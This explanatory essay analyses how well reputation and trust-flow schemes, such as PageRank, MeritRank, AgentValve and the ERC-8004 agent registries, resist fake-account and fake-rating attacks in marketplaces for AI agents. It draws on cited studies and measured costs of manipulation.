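Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives two standards for resisting an attack in which a participant replaces his one account with several. The attacker can arrange the ratings among his own accounts as he likes and divide the ratings that others gave him among those accounts, but he can't invent ratings from honest accounts. A reputation function is value-sybilproof if none of the attacker's accounts can get a higher score than his single account had. It is rank-sybilproof if none of them can catch up with anyone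 who used to rank above him.

The theorem is that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. The proof copies the whole network. Suppose Ann, Cal and Vic have each rated Ben highly, and nobody has rated Vic:

Ann → Ben, Cal → Ben, Vic → Ben

Ben ranks above Vic. Vic now opens four more accounts and has them repeat the pattern:

Ann′ → Ben′, Cal′ → Ben′, Vic′ → Ben′

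If we swap every account with its copy, the drawing stays the same, so a symmetric function must give Ben and Ben′ the same score. Vic owns Ben′, so he now has an account that scores as high as Ben's. Vic can do this in a network of any size, because he needs no help from honest accounts to make the copy.

Vic only ties for the top score, but he can make nine copies as easily as one. With nine of the ten top places, he has a 90% chance of being chosen by a buyer who picks at random among the top-rated sellers. Loiseau also lists a stronger version of the theorem, in which the attacker may add only one account, so even a market that managed to limit everyone to two accounts would not get the guarantee.

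Weighted liquid rank is symmetric if every account has the same default score and the market imports no outside scores. Weighting ratings by payment doesn't change this, since Vic can copy the payments too. The theorem doesn't account for the cost of the copy, so it doesn't rule out a market where fees make the attack unprofitable. It also assumes an exact copy, and Vic can't give accounts he opens today a year of history, so a scheme that uses account age is outside the proof until he has waited a year.

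### Scores from a chosen starting point

A scheme can avoid the theorem's conclusion by treating some accounts differently. If the calculation starts from Ann, Ann and Ann′ are no longer interchangeable. Trust flows from Ann to Ben, but the copies receive none because no link leads to them from Ann. The starting point can be the buyer requesting the scores, or a few accounts that the operators trust, like EigenTrust's pre-trusted users.

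PageRank shows how much this helps. Cheng and Friedman later calculated how far the best Sybil attack can raise a PageRank score, and a simple version follows from the PageRank formula. The attacker links his page only to k fake pages, and each of them links only back to him. With a restart share of 0.15, his score is

(restart + honest links + 0.85 × k × restart) / (1 − 0.85²)

where "restart" is the share of restarts that one page receives and "honest links" is what other people's links bring him. The table sets both to 1 and assumes that the network is so large that the fake pages don't noticeably reduce anyone's share. In the last column only trusted pages receive restarts, so the attacker and his fakes have none.

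| Fake pages | Restarts for every page | Restarts for trusted pages only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 38 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 314 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3,070 | 3.6 |

If PageRank's imaginary surfer can restart at any page, an attacker can use fake pages to raise his score without any useful limit. Restarting only at trusted pages limits the gain but doesn't make PageRank value-sybilproof. The first fake page still multiplies the attacker's score by 3.6, because it traps the surfer in a loop, but more fake pages don't raise it further. The attacker and his fakes together get at most 1 / 0.15 = 6.7 times what honest links bring in.

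Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse conjecture in *MeritRank* (2022) that a reputation system can't judge every kind of contribution, do without a trusted party and resist Sybil (fake) accounts at the same time. They therefore designed MeritRank to tolerate Sybil accounts but keep their benefit small. One of its settings, transitivity decay, reduces trust at each step away from the starting point. If a fifth is lost at each step, a chain of fake accounts behind the attacker can collect up to 4 times the attacker's own score (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4). If half is lost, the chain can collect at most the attacker's own score.

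Faster decay also hurts distant honest accounts. Someone five steps away keeps 33% of the trust in the first case and 3% in the second. Another setting, connectivity decay, reduces trust in accounts that the starting point can reach only through a single go-between. Groups of fakes are typically connected this way, but so are honest newcomers with one friend in the market. Nasrulin and colleagues demonstrated the method on records of interactions in MakerDAO, a blockchain organisation. They leave each community to choose its own settings.

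### Trust as a capacity

Maximum flow gives a stricter limit. Each link has a capacity, which is the amount that one account's owner is prepared to risk on another account. If the links were pipes, a seller's score, as seen by a particular buyer, would be the most that could flow from the buyer to the seller through all of them at once.

Suppose a swindler has thousands of fake accounts joined by links with a capacity of 1,000 each, but honest accounts have only two links into the group, each with a capacity of 10. Trust from honest accounts must pass through those two links, so the group can receive at most 20. Adding fake accounts or increasing the capacity of the links between them doesn't raise this limit. To raise it, the swindler needs an honest account to trust him more. Mathematicians call the links that separate the two sides a cut, and the flow across a cut can't exceed the cut's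 total capacity.

Maximum flow is therefore value-sybilproof. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues also call it rank-sybilproof in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), but Loiseau says it isn't, and an example supports him. Suppose a buyer trusts Vic with 10 and Ben with 5, and Vic trusts Ben with 10. Ben's score is 15 and Vic's is 10. Vic then opens a second account, which nobody trusts, and uses it instead of the first to vouch for Ben. Ben's score falls to 5, below Vic's, which is still 10.

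PathRank, which Loiseau lists as meeting both standards, avoids this because it ranks accounts by the length of their shortest path from the starting point. Vic can lengthen only the paths that run through him, and anyone whose shortest path runs through him already ranks below him. But PathRank uses only the shortest path, so a seller with fifty satisfied customers may rank no higher than a seller with one.

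For payments, the bigger problem is that the limit of 20 applies to each fake account separately. If the swindler has 10,000 accounts, each with a score of 20, and buyers pay each account $20 on the basis of that score, they can lose $200,000. Stannat and colleagues therefore add up the scores of all the attacker's accounts and compare the total with what he earned through honest work. Maximum flow fails by this measure because the total grows with the number of accounts while the honest work stays the same. Limiting the whole group's gains requires each transaction to use up capacity, so that the next can't use it too.

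### Votes and purchases that use up capacity

SumUp, a 2009 design for online voting, limits how many votes an attacker can cast through fake accounts. A trusted vote collector counts a vote only if one unit of flow can travel from the collector to the voter through the links between users. If honest users have three links to an attacker's group and each can carry one unit, he gets at most three votes, even with 3,000 accounts. SumUp also reduces an attacker's ability to vote after he repeatedly casts bogus votes.

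Thousands of honest votes may have to pass through the collector's few direct links, so SumUp gives links near the collector more capacity, based on the expected number of votes. An attacker who gets close to the collector can use this extra capacity too, so the limit of one vote per link holds with high probability but not always.

Bazaar (2011) applied the idea to online marketplaces and measured capacity in money. According to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), Bazaar calculates the flow between a buyer and a seller, sets capacity aside while a purchase is open, and removes it if the buyer reports fraud. A central operator runs Bazaar. AgentValve puts similar rules into a program on a blockchain, for AI agents that choose and pay sellers without a human checking each one.

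### How AgentValve limits a payment

An agent that wants to pay a seller $12 must first search off the blockchain for one or more paths to the seller with a combined spare capacity of $12. A program on the blockchain then checks the proposed paths, sends the money to the seller and reserves $12 of capacity along them. The buyer's feedback determines what happens to the reservation.

| Buyer's feedback | Reserved capacity | Buyer's direct link to the seller |
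|---|---|---|
| Good | Becomes available again | Grows by the price paid |
| Neutral, or none by the deadline | Becomes available again | Stays the same |
| Bad | Disappears for good | Stays the same |

If the swindler's group has two links of $10 and one buyer's $12 payment to it is open, other honest buyers can pay the group at most $8, whichever of its accounts they choose. If the first buyer complains, the $12 of capacity is lost, and the buyer doesn't get the money back because the seller received it at the start. After $20 of complaints, no honest buyer can pay the group until somebody extends new trust to it.

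The limit applies to the risk at one moment, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it doesn't cap losses over time, because good feedback creates new capacity. A customer who makes ten successful $10 purchases ends up with a direct link of $100, and can then lose $100 in one payment even though he never had more than $10 at risk before. A seller can still behave well and then cheat, but he has to earn the capacity from honest customers, and trade among his own accounts doesn't count.

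If a service takes longer to judge than the deadline allows, the capacity comes back before the victims know they have been cheated, and the swindler can take the same $20 again. A later deadline would help, but it would also tie up capacity for longer in honest trades. Different services probably need different deadlines, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

AgentValve begins with a set of trusted accounts called TrustRoots. A new seller can buy capacity from one of them for a non-refundable fee of the same amount. A swindler would have to pay $20 for the chance to steal $20, so he would gain nothing from a single theft. An honest beginner also pays $20, but he can use the capacity repeatedly, and good feedback from his customers adds to it. A swindler can also reuse the capacity if his victims miss the deadline. New buyers can make a first purchase through a TrustRoot without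 paying this fee.

Dishonest buyers can also do damage, because a false complaint destroys capacity on every link of the path, including links between honest accounts. To get a path into the honest part of the network, the attacker must pay honest sellers, and AgentValve limits the number of links in a path. If the limit is 16, each dollar he pays can destroy at most $15 of honest capacity. A test on an artificial network reached that figure, though Zhang and colleagues' stricter accounting, which counts all of the attacker's payments, gives a maximum of $14. The calculation does not include any money the attacker may get back through refunds.

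### Tests with 10,000 fake accounts

Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from payments on Ethereum between January and August 2026. It had 1,055 owners of AI agents and 1,628 links, and each link's capacity was the total that one owner had paid another. They assumed that every payment reflected a satisfactory transaction, which is generous. They then marked five parts of the network as hostile and attached up to 10,000 fake accounts to each.

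AgentValve was compared with two global scores, one that counted good reviews and one that added up the reported value of good transactions. Both let buyers pay more as the score rose. With one fake account, all three methods put the same amount at risk. With 10,000 fake accounts, the amount at risk was 10,000 times as large under the global scores and unchanged under AgentValve.

The proof already implies this result, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as intended. The number of honest links into each hostile region was fixed, whereas a real swindler would try to get more of them. The two global scores used for comparison were also easy to beat, because neither weighted reviews by the reviewer's reputation nor charged anything for a fake transaction.

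An AgentValve payment over a direct link cost about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees. At the same prices, a payment over a single path of eight links would cost about $0.11 to $0.56, and feedback would add $0.01 to $0.07. Ramji and colleagues found that the median payment on x402 was $0.01, so the fees would be at least four times the purchase price. AgentValve makes more sense for larger payments, or on a blockchain with much lower fees.

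### What the limits cost honest traders

A flow limit blocks honest strangers as well as fake accounts because it has no way to distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments of about $12 or less between owners connected by at least one path. Fifty succeeded, 44 failed because the network didn't have enough capacity by any route, and six failed because of AgentValve's limits on the number and length of paths. Those were the most generous limits tested. Under a stricter limit of at most four paths of six links, 41 payments succeeded.

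The sample also left out pairs with no path between them. Only 1.8% of the possible pairs had a path, so a payment between two owners picked at random would have had less than a 1% chance of succeeding. Real buyers don't pick at random, and 87% of the recorded payments went to someone the buyer had paid before. TrustRoots would add more links. In an artificial network of 8,192 accounts with six links each, all 100 payments succeeded with up to eight paths of eight links, so refusals may become rare if the market grows dense enough. However, a market has the fewest links when it is new, which is also when it most needs to let strangers trade.

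Popular sellers can run out of capacity even in a dense network. When 1,600 payments at a time competed for the same few routes in an artificial network of 2,048 accounts, only 37% succeeded, even though buyers could look for a new route after a refusal. All succeeded when demand was spread evenly. A malicious buyer can make the shortage worse by reserving capacity, waiting for the deadline and reserving it again. In the Ethereum network, removing the most important link broke 12% of the connections between pairs, and removing the top five broke 30%.

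Somebody also has to choose the trusted accounts. AgentValve's proof assumes that every TrustRoot is honest. If a market has only one TrustRoot, the owner of that TrustRoot decides which newcomers can start trading, and a decentralised market is supposed to avoid that kind of power. Adding more TrustRoots spreads the power but gives a swindler more people to deceive or bribe.

The scores are also harder to calculate. Traupman notes that maximum flow takes a lot of computation, and a score that starts from the buyer needs a separate calculation for each buyer. AgentValve uses an approximate search instead, which took a median of 63 milliseconds on the network of 8,192 accounts. A seller might have a score of 500 for one buyer and 0 for another, so he has no single number to show a new customer. A community that uses reputation to help decide who governs it needs each account to have one score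 that is the same for everyone. It could calculate every score from the same trusted accounts, but then whoever chose those accounts would have a large say in who governs.

A single global score avoids these difficulties but doesn't guarantee any limit on losses. In the earlier example, a ring matched an honest seller's total by paying $150 in fees, and could then cheat every buyer who believed the score. In AgentValve, the same circular payments would only widen the links between the ring's own accounts.

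Capacity is a poor guide to quality because it rises with sales volume, as the sum form of weighted liquid rank does. A market could use ratings to decide which sellers to recommend and flow to decide how much a buyer may pay them. Fake ratings could still lead buyers to a swindler, but his whole group could take no more at one time than the trust that honest accounts had extended to it.

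## What feedback in open AI-agent registries can support

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, and it has been live since 29 January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity and a link to a file describing its services. The identity is a token that the owner can sell, and the agent's ratings then go to the buyer. A second registry records feedback. The standard also includes a third registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had deployed it on the main networks by May 2026.

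A feedback record contains a number, up to two free-form tags, and an optional link to a file with evidence, such as a proof of payment. According to Quicknode's developer guide *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), the number comes with a count of decimal places, so 9977 with two decimals means 99.77. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the owner's authorised operators.

The registry has no official score for an agent. To get a score, a program supplies a list of reviewers and, optionally, a tag, and the registry returns the unweighted mean of their ratings. Each listed reviewer therefore has a rater weight of 1, and everyone else has a weight of 0. Any finer weighting has to happen outside the registry.

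Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* had stricter rules. The draft by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) required everyone to register as an agent, including clients who gave feedback. An agent also had to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted the task. Ethereum's later draft no longer made clients register, but it kept the authorisation and required scores to be between 0 and 100. The live version requires neither the authorisation nor that scale.

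These changes made feedback easier to give, but they also made it harder to weight by the rater's reputation. If every client were a registered agent, every rater could also receive ratings. Requiring authorisation would have stopped strangers from leaving false negative feedback about an agent they had never hired, though a dishonest operator could still have authorised his own fake clients. The designers expected other people to build reputation systems for the raters.

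### The first months of feedback

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all identity and feedback records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 agents and 155,300 feedback records. Most of the agents were placeholders, and only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description listing at least one service.

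| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback once flagged records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
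| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

To estimate the cost in the last row, the team took tags that seemed to use a 0–100 scale and counted how many perfect ratings would lift each agent's mean to 90. The median agent needed one, so the cost is the transaction fee for one record. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten perfect ratings, which cost less than three cents on Base.

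This calculation caps ratings at 100, but the registry accepts numbers as large as 10^38, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero.

However, little money was at stake. The median Base agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received 70 cents, which is still 259 times the cost of the attack. They didn't study whether any buyer had lost money because of manipulated scores.

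The registries have grown a lot since then. Around 1 December 2026, the data company ASPERN counted 2.36 million registrations and 911,582 ratings, and 34% of the ratings came from ten addresses. Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 identities for October, so the registration total probably depends on which blockchains one includes.

### What a shared funder proves

Someone usually has to send a new blockchain account a little of the network's currency so that it can pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose first funds came from the same source, directly or through a chain of other accounts. They excluded sources that were smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain.

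A shared funding source is evidence that one party controls the accounts, but it doesn't prove it. An exchange may send withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and a platform may give all its new users money for fees. Xiong and colleagues don't describe removing exchange accounts from the analysis, so many of the flagged reviewers may be independent. They call the groups candidates for coordinated campaigns, which is a better description than "Sybil accounts".

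The test can also miss cheats who fund each account from a different source, and by design it excludes accounts funded through a contract. On Base, the team found 80 reviewer accounts that one operator had funded through a contract. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction. This pattern suggests common control much more strongly than a shared funder alone does.

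The largest flagged groups also behaved suspiciously. On BNB Smart Chain, one program almost certainly ran 20 reviewer accounts that had the same funder. These accounts wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of those ratings and wrote 6,295 of them within 24 hours.

Automatic ratings aren't necessarily fraudulent, because a monitoring service might publish its readings this way. Some agents had both flagged and unflagged feedback, so the team could compare their scores with and without the flagged records. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged records lowered the score by a median of 9.1 points, which would be unusual for a campaign of fake praise. On Ethereum, they raised it by 11 points, and by 15.9 points among agents that offered a service, which looks more like promotion.

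For rater weighting, independence matters more than motive. Twenty accounts run by one program should count as one opinion, even if the program is honest. Treating all accounts with the same funder as one reviewer would achieve this, but it would also count fifty strangers as one reviewer if they funded their accounts from the same exchange.

### Who rates the reviewers

In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined Ethereum's records up to 9 June 2026 and found that ordinary blockchain accounts wrote most of the feedback and registered agents rarely rated one another. Nearly all reviewers would therefore keep the default score in weighted liquid rank, and their equal weights would cancel out, as they do for buyers whom nobody rates.

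A scheme could try to find an agent that each reviewer owns and weight the reviewer's ratings by that agent's score, but this would probably help only a few reviewers. The company ASPERN could match 916 of the 97,593 addresses that had ever paid an agent in its data to a known agent, or less than 1%. Some of the others may also belong to agents, since an address doesn't show whether a person or a program uses it.

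Most rated agents also have too few raters for weighting to make a difference. ASPERN found that 217,859 of 236,802 rated agents (92%) had exactly one rater. In the ratio form, a single rater's weight cancels out, so even an accurate reputation score for every rater wouldn't help with these agents.

A scheme for these registries therefore has to treat a single rating as weak evidence. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a platform where AI agents share ratings of services and tools. Cairn does this with a Beta model, which weighs favourable against unfavourable evidence and moves a score away from its starting point only as evidence accumulates. If such a model starts every agent with one favourable and one unfavourable point, one perfect rating gives a score of 2/3 = 0.67, and fifty give 51/52 = 0.98. This makes a high score more expensive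 to fake, but a cheat can still buy fifty ratings on Base for 14 cents.

### Matching payments to ratings

Weighting ratings by x402 payments would discard nearly all of the feedback that Xiong and colleagues collected. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the records. The other reviewers may have used free services or paid in another way.

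Even when a reviewer has paid someone, the blockchain often doesn't show which agent did the work. Several agents may share a wallet. Many paid jobs also go through the Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds the buyer's money in escrow until the job is done. All deposits go to the same address and carry no job number. The escrow later pays the provider at another address, and in the team's data none of these payout addresses matched a wallet an agent had declared in the registry.

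Some reviewers do cite a payment. On Base, 770 records included a declared proof, and Xiong and colleagues' funding test flagged 713 of them. The team concludes that declared proofs do not show whether feedback is genuine, because a reviewer can enter any data. But 669 of the 770 records cite a reference number that leads to a real payment, in all but one case into the shared escrow, so at least 612 of the flagged records must cite a real payment.

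Cheats may have paid themselves through the escrow or copied the numbers from other people's payments. Or the funding test may have wrongly flagged many genuine customers because one platform funded their accounts. Checking whether each reviewer made the payment they cited would rule out copying, but it wouldn't show whether a customer was independent of the seller.

### Numbers without a common scale

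Readers of the registry can't interpret a number without its tag. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives examples in which 560 is a response time in milliseconds under one tag, where lower is better, and revenue in dollars under another, where higher is better.

A rating's tag doesn't always identify its scale. On Ethereum, some reviewers used the tag "review" for a scale of 0 to 5 and others for a scale of 0 to 100. A 4 with that tag could therefore mean 0.8 or 0.04 on the 0 to 1 scale that weighted liquid rank uses. On Base, all 2,946 ratings with the tag "trade" were 0, and all 957 with the tag "miner-vouch" were 1.

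Even star ratings need an agreed conversion to numbers. SATI suggests storing one star as 20 and two stars as 40. Dividing by 100 turns one star, the worst rating, into 0.2, so in the sum form every one-star complaint would add to the seller's total. Setting one star to 0 avoids this.

Mixed scales also make it hard to import scores from elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found almost no correlation between the two scores. But nearly all these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, and such a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect.

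### Which changes should come first

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard. For a weighted scheme, the most urgent is a fixed scale for each tag, because weighting a rating is pointless if nobody knows what the number means. They propose a list that gives every tag a unit, a range and a direction, with one standard tag for an overall rating. The registry would reject values outside the range. Some developers already do something similar in their own software, such as a modified version of the registry that limits all ratings to between 0 and 100.

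Proof of interaction should come next. The team would require every record to refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task, or at least have the registry mark the records that do. To weight ratings by payment, the registry would also need to check that the reviewer paid the agent before rating it, and record the amount. Payments between identifiable parties could supply the links that a flow limit such as AgentValve needs.

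Proof of payment alone wouldn't stop fraud. Adding a fake payment to a fake rating on Base would raise the cost from about 0.3 cents to 2 cents, at the average x402 fee that Ramji and colleagues report. The escrow is more expensive for a cheat who hires himself, because it deducts fees for the platform and the evaluator.

The scheme must also limit the influence of each party that controls accounts, because otherwise a cheat's accounts can raise one another's rater weights. The team suggests grouping reviewers by funding source or verified identity, capping each group's influence and barring an owner's group from rating his agents. Grouping by funding source is easier to apply, but a cheat who knows the rule can fund his accounts separately. If the scheme groups everyone who uses the same exchange, honest reviewers in that group lose influence. Verified identity avoids both problems, but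 it requires reviewers to prove who they are.

Xiong and colleagues also want the cost of influence to rise with the value at stake. One option is to weight ratings by payment, as weighted liquid rank already does. The other is to have reviewers put up a stake that they lose if a review is successfully disputed, but then somebody has to judge disputes over jobs worth a few cents.

Registries can leave robust averages for later, apart from simple limits. The team found one reviewer who had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Averaging each reviewer's repeated ratings of an agent would make them count as one. The team also suggests replacing the mean with a median, which one extreme rating can't move far. But when an agent has only one rating, the median is that rating. If an agent has three honest ratings, a cheat can control the median with four fake ones, which cost about a cent on Base.

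### Systems that weight raters now

Bittensor weights its validators by stake. Nookplot, a platform where AI agents post, follow and vouch for one another, uses PageRank instead. Nookplot was an important source of registrations on Base, where an associated account received 6,975 agent identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

When one agent vouches for another, Nookplot adds a link to its network. It runs PageRank on this network with a restart probability of 0.15 for up to 20 rounds, then uses the scores to weight vouches and votes on posts. By default, an account with less than half the average PageRank score has no influence on others.

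The developers write that a ring of fake accounts keeps a score near zero if no reputable agent vouches for it, but this isn't true of ordinary PageRank, where a closed group receives its full share of the restarts. If two new accounts vouch only for each other, each gets at least the average score, which is twice the score needed to have influence. Restarting only from trusted accounts would prevent this, but the developers don't describe such a rule.

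Suppose someone adds 100 fake accounts to a network of 1,000 and has them vouch for one another in a circle. If all 100 then upvote another account's only post, the formula for post quality raises that account's score from a neutral 50 to about 95 out of 100.

Nookplot's overall score is the average of six components, and PageRank affects only two of them. The other four are the account's age and its numbers of followers, posts and communities. A year-old account with 50 followers and 100 posts in ten communities gets full marks on all four. If its post quality is neutral and nobody vouches for it, it still scores 75 out of 100, even if all 50 followers are fake. The developers give no measurements of how well the score predicts good work or withstands an attack.

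Nookplot can also send its scores to the ERC-8004 registry. It uses its own wallet for this, because owners can't rate their own agents. If a program selects only this wallet's ratings, the registry's plain mean gives it a weighted score. But the wallet counts as one rater, even though its scores may combine ratings from hundreds of raters, so some of the concentration in ASPERN's figures may come from platforms reporting their own scores.

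Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) sets out a simpler rule for a small payment project. The project's program recognises feedback only from a list of trusted raters who follow a fixed format. This prevents new fake accounts from having any influence, but it also excludes ordinary customers, and someone has to choose the trusted raters.

In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose relying on verifiers to assess each task's outcome. The task's owner specifies how they should check the work, and each agent has a separate reputation record for each context. Policies then use these records to determine which agent gets a task and whether its work needs a stricter check. The scores depend on the verifiers' honesty, so the system still needs a way to decide which verifiers to believe.

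Ramji and colleagues don't use ratings. They weight other customers by the sellers they share with the buyer. Suppose a buyer has spent $4 with one seller, and another customer has spent $8 with that seller and $8 with a second seller the buyer doesn't know. In one version of the method, this adds $4, the smallest of the three amounts, to the second seller's score. A customer who spent $1 with each seller would add only $1.

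In a test on past x402 payments by 813 buyers, this weighted version put the new seller each buyer paid next at the top of that buyer's list 20.0% of the time. Counting every customer of a shared seller equally did slightly better, at 23.2%, but it would let an attacker reach the top of all 813 lists for $358, compared with $4,330 under the weighted version.

This is better evidence for weighting than Nookplot offers, but it comes from a simulation on old data. The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't own any seller the buyer already uses. The method doesn't work for a buyer who has never bought anything, and the test measured buyers' choices, not their satisfaction.

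### SingularityNET and the newest standards

It is unclear whether SingularityNET's marketplace uses weighted liquid rank today. In 2026, Znidar and Kolonin, who both work at SingularityNET, listed blockchain governance, social media and online communities among the uses of the earlier scheme. They cited only the 2019 simulations for marketplaces, and wrote that their extended version needs further work before real-world deployment.

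Ethereum's standards repository added two draft standards for AI agents in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026). ERC-8436 sets out procedures for group decisions, and ERC-8444 specifies how agents can point to skills, tasks and identities on a blockchain. A common way to identify tasks might eventually help connect a rating to a particular job, but neither draft is a proposal for weighting reviewers.
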